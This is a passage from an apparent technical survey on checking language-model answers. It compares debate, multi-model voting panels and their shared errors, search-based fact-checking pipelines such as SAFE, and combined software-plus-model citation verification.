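Defenders of debate accept the martingale result for identical agents and look for setups where its assumptions don't hold. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two. The first is to sample ten answers and start the debate with five that differ as much as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in the starting set from 79% to 91%. The second is to train agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. If confident answers are right more often, giving them more weight in the counts can raise the expected belief in the right answer.

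With both changes, debate scored 76.9% on MMLU with Qwen, compared with 76.4% for a vote over five answers, and 71.3% compared with 71.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. The gains on GPQA were larger, from 33.5% to 36.1% with Qwen and from 29.0% to 35.2% with Llama. However, the vote used models without the extra training. When Zhu and colleagues trained agents to combine diverse answers but left out the confidence scores, GPQA accuracy was 35.3% and 35.0%, so most of that gain didn't depend on confidence. Relying on confidence could also make results worse when errors are self-consistent, because a model may assign them full confidence.

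*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also uses training to break the martingale. It adds a term to the counting model for the agent's critique of what it has read. If training makes that critique favor the right answer, the average belief drifts toward that answer.

Different models may make different mistakes, so mixing them can help, but most of the benefit seems to come from pooling their answers, which doesn't require any discussion. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. But the vote scored 89.4% overall, against 88.4% for debate. Debate significantly beat the vote in only one setting, by 2.8 points on MMLU, where teams had five agents from four models, with two copies of the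 weakest.

Agents have a clearer reason to discuss a question when they hold different evidence. Copies with the same prompt have no new facts to exchange, so Zhao and colleagues' limit on repeated questioning applies to them too. But an agent that has read a document the others haven't can tell them a new fact, which it couldn't do by voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists different evidence as one of three conditions under which communication can help. The others are an outside check that accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones, and agents that share fewer errors.

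Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did poorly in a test of debate with divided evidence. Five copies had to choose among four candidates. All five saw criteria that favored the wrong candidate, and each saw two of the six criteria that favored the right one. Debate found the right candidate in 18.2% of cases, compared with 7.7% for a vote among five agents with the same partial views. Both are below the 25% expected from guessing. Debate was also less accurate than a control in which the agents read messages about unrelated cases (24.8%). The agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. A single copy that saw all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time, so there is little reason to divide evidence that fits into one context.

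Debate has also had some success in fact-checking. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), agents with roles such as "Critic" and "News Author" discuss the accuracy of long texts and then vote. In one case, three agents agreed on a wrong verdict in the first round, but one reconsidered in the second and the group reached the right verdict. A vote after the first round would have produced the wrong verdict. The paper reports that groups outperformed single agents, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several verdicts.

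## Panels of different models

In a panel, several different models each receive the same question or claim in a separate session, and their answers are combined, usually by majority vote. A panel improves on fresh sessions of one model only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one from the company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random wrong choices would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have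 ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random wrong choices.

Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so two unrelated models could still choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, two correct answers also count as a shared error. But a majority vote fails whenever most models choose the same tempting wrong option, so the 60% figure is still a problem for panels.

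More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, a shared company added 6.6, and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Accurate models may share errors partly because the questions they still miss have the most tempting wrong options.

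A different name also doesn't guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own counted as correct.

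### The effective number of votes

The Condorcet theorem assumes independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent voters a real panel is equivalent to. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The calculation starts from the correlation φ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges err on exactly the same items. Suppose k judges have the same error rate and every pair has correlation φ. The share of judges that err on an item then has variance (σ²/k)[1 + (k − 1)φ], where σ² is the variance for a single judge. For n independent judges, the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

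n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

The average correlation between Kohli's judges was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation are worth 1.95. Adding more judges with that correlation can't raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

None of the tests measured factual recall. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took the most common label among 100 human annotators as correct. In RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses. The last column gives the accuracy that a simulation predicted for independent judges with the same error rates.

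| Test | Effective votes | Panel vote | Best judge | Vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every test, but identifying that judge required an answer key. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, 4.5 points below the panel's vote. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

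Unanimous verdicts were also more accurate than split ones. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the rest, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. But about one in 11 unanimous verdicts was wrong, compared with the roughly one in 5,000 expected if the judges had been independent.

Some MNLI items are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most annotators may have read the sentence differently rather than made a mistake. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

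Choosing judges from different families barely helped. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

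### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives an upper limit on a panel's accuracy. If all the models are wrong on a share β of the questions, any rule that picks one of their answers is also wrong on those questions, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. This limit applies to majority votes, weighted votes and programs that send each question to the most suitable model.

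The correlations between pairs of models can't reveal β. Take two pools of three models, each answering four questions:

| Question | Models that fail in pool A | Models that fail in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 and 3 |

In both pools, every model fails on two questions and every pair fails together on exactly one. All pairwise correlations are zero, so the formula for effective votes gives three for each pool, even though β is 25% in pool A and zero in pool B.

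The ceiling also predicts the accuracy of a majority vote poorly. In pool A, the vote gets three of the four questions right. In pool B, where the ceiling is 100%, two models fail on each of the last three questions. If those two give the same wrong answer each time, the vote gets only one question right.

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, all 67 failed 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Choosing a correct model for each problem whenever there was one would have given 94.8% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. In a separate test with 15 models, four programs that tried to choose the right model from the question captured at most 9% of the possible gain.

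The format of the questions had a large effect on β. For each of the 130 multiple-choice questions tested from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models gave the right answer. Chen then asked 79 of the questions without the options, and every model failed on 10 of them, or 12.7%. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 22%. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

Guessing probably explains much of this change. Twenty models guessing at random among four options will all be wrong only 0.3% of the time, so a large panel almost always contains a right answer even if every member is guessing. Some questions may also become ambiguous without their options. The free-response figure is more relevant to factual checking, which usually has no list of options, although a true-or-false check also allows lucky guesses.

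### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions that depend mostly on recall. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, or about 19 fewer correct answers.

The researchers conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes. They report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure appears to be the share of those models that chose the most popular wrong option, which is a looser measure than the agreement between pairs of models that Kim and colleagues used. It is automatically 100% for any question that only one model gets wrong.

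The models' unequal ability is also part of the explanation. The weakest model scored 57.7% and the average was 74.6%. The vote scored almost ten points above that average and beat all but the four strongest of the 15 models. Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant, so someone who had tested the models on similar questions would have been right to use Gemini alone.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if fifteen guessers answered four-option questions at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them. The result is therefore little evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the group "knows" the answer but voting fails to bring it out. No model was right on the remaining five questions, and at least two of those were arguably unfair, since one required a document that the prompt left out and another was ambiguous.

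When the same models wrote answers in their own words, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual correctness. The researchers didn't test voting on those answers, which would require deciding when two legal explanations agree.

Two other recent studies also found little or no gain. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models on medical questions scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best model, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best committee of four, chosen with hindsight, reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether answers were correct. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above the best single judge.

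### Giving better models more weight

A plain vote does worst when its members differ in ability. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points worse on MMLU-Pro and 2 points worse on a mix of easier tests, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

One remedy is to weight the votes. If a model is right with probability π and otherwise picks at random among m wrong candidates, and the models' errors are independent, the best weight for its vote is ln[πm / (1 − π)]. With four candidate answers, m is 3. A model that is right 75% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and one that is right 40% of the time gets ln 2, or 0.69. Three of the weaker models have a combined weight of 2.08, just too little to outvote the stronger one.

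These weights normally require an answer key. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimated them from the pattern of agreement alone:

1. Assume initial reliabilities and use them to calculate how likely each candidate answer is to be right.
2. Re-estimate each model's reliability from how much of its support went to the likely answers.
3. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

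This method also used how each model's support was spread over the candidate answers, not only its top choice. On 1,560 questions, it scored 76.9% with nine models of up to 3 billion parameters, 2.0 points above the best single model in the panel. The published gains imply that a plain majority vote scored about 63%.

Kohli had less success with a similar method. It lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI. Those judges were closer in ability, so reweighting them had less potential benefit. The method can also fail when several models share an error, because it may treat their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

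Training on labeled examples can give larger gains. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a separate program to choose among the answers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four tests, the program scored 4.6 points above the best model and 8.1 above a majority vote. It also made fewer errors on common misconceptions. It needed about 800 labeled questions from each test, which someone checking claims on a new subject is unlikely to have.

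### Different models of similar ability

Testing whether mixing models helps in itself requires models that are about equally good. Chen used six that scored between 74% and 86.5%. Three answers from different models beat three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across all 60 ways of splitting the data. On MATH-500, it was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

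The error correlation was 0.80 between samples of the same model and 0.42 between different models. By the formula for effective votes, three samples of one model count as 1.15 independent votes, and three different models count as 1.63. Using different models therefore provides some of the independence that new sessions with the same model lack, but still far less than three independent votes would.

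Company names are a poor guide to which models will differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried using file compression to measure how differently two models write. They gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of responses together, because two responses that share patterns compress better together than apart. They then corrected for length and for how often each character appears.

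Models that differed more on this measure shared modestly fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests. Under majority vote, panels of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other equally capable panels, and slightly more right ones. A panel gave no answer unless at least three members agreed, so some of the avoided errors became unanswered questions. Differences in the meaning of the responses didn't predict fewer shared errors once the researchers accounted for this measure.

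### A second reviewer from another company

In an experiment described earlier, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 texts that contained 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

Those figures come from the first run, which was Claude's best. Over all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors, compared with 30.0–42.7% for two Claude reviews.

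The advantage may come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from its being a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors in the 29 texts for which both reviews succeeded, and a mixed pair found 56.6% of the same errors. The difference could easily be due to chance. Using GPT-5.4 for both reviews would give much of the gain that comes from replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review. A fair test would need two reviewers that are equally good alone, which Song didn't have.

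The two models missed partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 errors that both found. That overlap was larger than the 24 or so expected if their findings had been unrelated, but far from complete. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

On average, a single GPT-5.4 review found 58% of the planted factual errors, compared with 48% for Claude and 35% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the small test on news articles, three GPT-5.4 reviews together found 76.7% of the known errors and three Claude reviews found 55.8%. All six together found 86.0%, but that gain may come from using more reviews rather than from mixing models.

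A reviewer model from another company can also produce new kinds of false positives. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false positives to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly reported that a feature or tool associated with Claude didn't exist.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also makes it hard to tell whether a panel helps because its members are different models or because they are more capable. A panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking chose among answers written by Qwen3-235B. Its choices beat a vote over Qwen's own answers by 2.6 points on GPQA and 2.8 on MMLU-Pro. The paper describes the panel members as among the strongest reasoning models available, so they may have known more than Qwen. A panel of only open models also beat the vote, which suggests the result doesn't depend on Claude.

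### False claims that two models accept

The newest measurement comes from November 2026 and concerns true-or-false checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, whether claims from five datasets were true. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, false agreement equals

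p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 40% of false claims, and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.36. Both accept 0.16 + 0.36 × 0.24, or 24.6%, of the false claims. The first term is the overlap that independent models would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers the total to 22.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but choosing models that accept only 30% of false claims lowers it to 16.6%.

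In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims on average, largely because they tended to answer yes. When the researchers raised the threshold for a yes, this share fell to 13.3%, of which 9.3 percentage points came from the models' separate error rates and 4.0 from correlation between their errors.

Researchers tested the effect of model family using probes trained on the models' activations, rather than using the models' written verdicts. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair on known claims is much more useful than just picking models from two different companies.

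The researchers also report that, for the typical pair of models, 8–37% of the claims both accepted were false on three of the tests, which covered yes-or-no questions, textual inference and film reviews. The figure was below 3% on short factual statements, such as that one number is larger than another. These figures assume equal numbers of true and false claims, so they would be lower for a more accurate draft.

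Checking each claim together with its opposite can detect some false agreement without an answer key. If two models both accept that a museum opened in 1931 and that it didn't, one of those claims must be false, and both models have accepted it. With the stricter threshold, this test caught 30–78% of the false agreements, depending on the dataset. It can't detect false agreement when both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

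Checkers also miss the same items when they verify references. In *HALLMARK* (2026), Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed the same 30 invented citations. Verifiers with similar false-alarm rates generally made similar errors, so adding another of the same type helped little. Ding likewise found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on GPQA.

### Why some pairs rarely share errors

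Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Much of the difference from Kim and colleagues' results comes from which questions each study counted. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues counted every question on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama answered correctly.

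Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A second model also gets 60 of those 200 wrong, and on 36 of them it gives the same wrong answer. The overlap is 60% of the questions both models got wrong (36 of 60), but only 18% of all the first model's errors (36 of 200). Tan and colleagues' stricter test for a shared error would lower the figure further.

Their questions also had no answer options. Without a short list of tempting choices, two wrong answers are less likely to match. This is compatible with Chen's finding that all the models failed together more often on free-response questions, because Chen counted failures whether or not the wrong answers were the same. When models give different wrong answers to the same question, the disagreement at least shows that some answer is wrong, although a vote still can't find the right one.

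The decision to add a second model should depend on what share of all the first model's errors it repeats. In the example, the second model would give a different answer on 164 of the 200 errors. If it also matches 720 of the first model's 800 correct answers, the two agree on 756 questions and are right on 95% of them, compared with 80% for the first model alone. On the other 36, both models give the same wrong answer, and if each does so every time, further sessions of either one won't reveal the errors.

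## Checking claims against outside sources

An outside source can reveal mistakes that models repeat in every session. A verifier can consult a search engine, a database or a folder of files for facts that the models never learned. It still has to find the right source and read it correctly.

### The SAFE pipeline

Many systems that check long answers against the web follow the design of SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. SAFE checks one claim at a time:

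1. A language model splits each sentence into separate claims. "The museum opened in 1931 and its founder was a miller" becomes two.
2. The model rewrites each claim to make sense alone.
3. The model writes a Google query, reads the results and refines the query. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a version with five queries per claim and three results per query.
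4. The model judges whether the results support the claim. The possible labels, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists them, are supported, unsupported and irrelevant.

Unlike Chain-of-Verification, SAFE gives the verifier new evidence as well as a fresh context.

In early results reported in *MAD-Fact*, SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators on 72% of claims and was judged correct in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three annotators with internet access checked 786 claims from biographies, and SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84.5%. It took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response. The paper's own method, which used one query per claim, matched the annotators on 89.3%. SAFE's five queries often returned the same results, so the extra searches added little evidence and may have distracted the verifier.

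SAFE does much worse on long research reports written by AI agents. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested it on 621 claims from 15 such reports, with GPT-4.1 as the verifier. SAFE labeled 55.9% correctly, while accepting every claim would have scored about 60%. It accepted only 41% of the supported claims. Checkers like SAFE rely on short search excerpts and tend to reject claims the excerpts don't confirm, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread over a whole paper.

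The paper's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the whole report to understand what the claim means. It then finds and summarizes documents, looks for further details in each one, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. It was right on 83.4% of the claims with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and on 87.2% with GPT-5. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels partly based on DeepFact-Eval's own verdicts. On two older benchmarks, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, it matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the published labels, respectively.

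When the experts worked alone on reports in their own fields, they correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims, most of which the researchers had altered to make them false. After three rounds of reviewing the agents' verdicts and evidence, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Agreement with unaided human raters is therefore a poor test of a verifier when claims can take hours to check.

### Claims that lose their meaning outside the text

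Splitting a text into claims gives each one a fresh context, but it also removes the sentences that explain what the claim refers to. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim might be just "John Smith supports government regulations". A search could find him opposing healthcare regulation, and the verifier would reject a claim that was true in context.

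To measure how often missing context changes a verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson extracted claims from answers by Microsoft's Copilot with four methods, including SAFE's. They had a model add all the missing context to each claim, then checked both versions with a web search. With Google, the added context changed the verdict on 11.5–13.0% of claims, depending on the extraction method, and on 12.5% of SAFE's. Each version had its own search, so some verdicts may have changed because the searches found different pages.

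Rewriting a claim to stand alone can introduce new errors. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, give the example of "He began his wrestling career", from a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The rewritten claim included his name but also gave him another wrestler's real name. The verifier accepted the original claim and rejected the rewritten one. Their method, also called DnDScore, gives the verifier both versions and a reference document, and asks it to judge only the original claim.

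They tested this on biographies written by 12 models, using Wikipedia as the reference. The verifier accepted 35.9% of the short claims on their own, 47.7% of the rewritten claims, and 51.6% when it saw both versions. Seeing both versions instead of only the short claim changed 17.0% of the verdicts, almost all from false to true. Many of the short claims were probably rejected because they lacked names, since a verifier can't confirm that "she" appeared in several television series.

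However, Wanner and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so the higher acceptance rate could also mean that the extra context made the verifier too lenient. One of their examples suggests this risk. The verifier rejected the true claim "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" but accepted a rewritten version that called him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, who is his brother-in-law.

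The method that Wanner and colleagues use to split and rewrite claims also did worst in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison. 10.9% of its claims didn't follow from the original text, compared with 3.4% for SAFE and 1.0% for Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own method. Claimify extracts no claims from a sentence if its meaning is unclear even in context, which happened with at most 5.4% of sentences.

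### Keeping the preceding sentences in view

Another solution is to leave the sentence unchanged and give the verifier the preceding text. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ContextCheck*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to check sentences this way. In their example, a text compares two phones, recommends "the former" and then adds, "Its body is made of titanium." The verifier receives the earlier sentences and the manufacturer's specifications, identifies which phone "its" refers to, and checks the material.

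Yin and colleagues tested ContextCheck on sentences that depend on earlier ones, taken from summaries of broadcast interviews. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. ContextCheck scored 91.4, compared with 80.1 for the next best open verifier. On summaries of city council meetings, the scores were 92.2 and 79.7. On 14 standard single-sentence tests, the better version of ContextCheck was only slightly ahead of the best open competitor, at 73.5 against 72.8.

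Most of the large gain probably doesn't come from the preceding sentences. When the researchers removed them from both training and testing, ContextCheck's score on the meeting summaries fell from 92.2 to 88.6, still far above the next best verifier. It also kept an 11-point lead on the interview summaries after GPT-5 rewrote the sentences to make sense without context. Much of this lead may come from ContextCheck's training data, which included summaries from the same two collections, labeled by nearly the same panel of models. The tests also kept only sentences on which the whole panel agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases.

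The context still appears to add around four points, and a verifier can have it without seeing the whole conversation. Yin and colleagues give the verifier only the earlier sentences of the text being checked as context. These sentences can contain errors, but the verifier can compare them with a source.

### Investigating disputed and agreed claims separately

Searching for evidence on every claim takes a lot of work, and repeated answers can help a verifier decide where to look. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt the same office task ten times and then check the results. The tasks involved producing reports, spreadsheets or code from a folder of files. On one set of banking, law and consulting tasks, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right on 74% of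 the claims, but the most common value was right on only 47%.

VeriHarness treats the two kinds of claims differently:

1. A disagreement resolver compares the competing values and looks for evidence that would decide between them.
2. In a separate context, a consensus challenger looks for ways in which the agreed values could be wrong, and for requirements that every attempt missed.
3. A third context receives both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

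The verifier has no internet access. It reads source files, checks which version of a document is final, and recomputes totals. In the paper's example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft and give 100 million dollars, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million. The resolver finds that the final report replaces the draft. The challenger finds that the currency should be euros. Voting could not have revealed this error because all three attempts gave the figure in dollars.

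The table shows average scores on five benchmarks. These scores measure the quality of the finished work, such as the share of tasks done correctly, rather than the share of true claims.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that can't open the files | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Judge that can open the files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
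| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| The same, with both investigations in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| The same, without written guides on what to check | 51.3 | 53.8 |

VeriHarness beat majority voting by 4.1 points with Gemini and 3.3 with Claude when it only chose an attempt, and by 5.9 and 5.7 when it also made corrections. Letting a simple judge open the files improved its choices by 2.1 and 1.0 points. The written guides, which list common mistakes for each type of document, helped about as much or more. Putting the two investigations in separate contexts added only 0.8 points.

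Even with evidence, claims that the attempts agreed on remained difficult to verify. When all ten attempts at a banking, law or consulting task gave the same answer, choosing among them gained 0.6 points over an average attempt, compared with 6.1 points when they disagreed. The challenger never rejected a correct claim that the attempts agreed on, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of these misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs prior information about where such mistakes usually occur.

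### Separating the evidence from the fresh context

Every version in VeriHarness checked the work in a new session, so the 0.8-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of leaving the original session. To separate that benefit from the effect of outside evidence, a study would need to check the same claims in the original session and in a new one, each with and without the evidence. No study seems to have tested all four combinations.

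*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) covers half of this design. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 judged claims with the same prompt but different evidence. The claims were a sample of 63 from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that fact-checkers had assessed, and a sample of 55 about the climate.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC | Climate claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
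| Passages from a simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Passages known to be relevant | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Good evidence added four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on the climate claims, which is too few to measure the benefit precisely. Poor evidence reduced the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC by 27. Information about some of these claims may have been in Claude's training data, which would make its accuracy without evidence higher than it would be on new claims.

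Evidence helps far more when facts have changed. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested claims about things like company revenue and whether a person is still alive. Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model, excluding questions the models declined to answer. Opening pages also seemed to help. On sports questions, answers based only on search excerpts were out of date 20.2% of the time, compared with 2.1% (one of 48) when the model cited a page it had opened.

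A model can answer less accurately after a failed search than it would from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the right answer from a search index. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory in at least one of four attempts, but only 8.0% when it searched the remaining documents. Ideally, a model would ignore useless results and keep its original answer, or report that it found no support.

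Many evaluations avoid this problem by giving the verifier passages that human annotators have selected. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when a verifier had to find evidence in full document collections instead. A high score on selected passages is therefore weak evidence that a system will check new claims well.

Models can also reach a verdict without using the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that verifiers often kept the same verdict after researchers removed the passages supporting it. Training on examples with missing evidence largely fixed this. Without that training, one measure of how much verdicts depended on evidence fell from 99.06 to 10.75, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. So accuracy alone can't show whether a verifier is using its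 sources or relying on what it learned in training.

### Agreement over the same bad documents

Verifiers that use the same evidence can make the same mistakes, even if they would have made different ones from memory. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer 100 questions using the same five documents. When all five documents were corrupted, the models' average agreement was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their combined answer was wrong 99% of the time.

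With sound documents, average agreement was 0.94, so agreement was not a useful warning sign. It fell to 0.84, though, when four of the five documents were corrupted, because the models then had conflicting evidence. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

These documents were an extreme case, and ordinary search results will usually include some accurate pages. But the same thing can happen on a smaller scale whenever several verifiers read the same outdated article. Mohanty and colleagues argue that independence comes from isolating the evidence rather than from using models by different companies. They point to an earlier design in which a model answers from each document separately before a program combines the answers, so one bad document can affect only one answer. This still fails if most of the documents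 are wrong, which can happen because web pages often copy facts from one another.

### Checks that ordinary software can make

Some parts of a check have exact answers. A program can look up whether a paper with a given identifier exists and whether a journal has retracted it, compare the authors and year in a citation with a library record, and search a document for a quoted sentence. Given the same records, it returns the same result every time, and someone can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. These tasks don't require judgment, so using a language model for them adds an unnecessary chance of error. For example, a comparison with library records would probably have caught the wrong author names that a fresh session missed in Song's draft paper.

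But a citation can pass all of these tests and still not support the claim. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026), two models checked 100 biomedical claims without search. One model gave identification numbers from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for 97 of the claims, and the other did so for 80. The numbers belonged to real papers, but almost none of the papers were relevant. The HalluHard results showed a similar gap for models with web search.

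Deciding whether a passage supports a claim usually requires understanding both. A paper may report that a drug worked in mice, while the claim is about patients. A quotation may be exact but come from a paragraph describing a view that the author rejects. Simple rules can't reliably catch these mismatches, so this step still needs a language model or a person.

The two kinds of checks can run in sequence. A program first rejects citations that don't exist and quotations that aren't in the source, then passes the relevant text to a model with a narrower question, such as whether this paragraph supports this sentence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a similar verifier, in which software checks the location of each piece of evidence and a model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. If the software can't retrieve a source, the system can mark the claim as unresolved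 instead of judging it true or false.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) also points out that a claim supported by a source may still be false, because the source itself may be wrong. Its fact-checking agent therefore looks for evidence beyond the cited pages, and it also checks statements without citations. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) reports that no benchmark yet tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

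## Training a model on its own agreement

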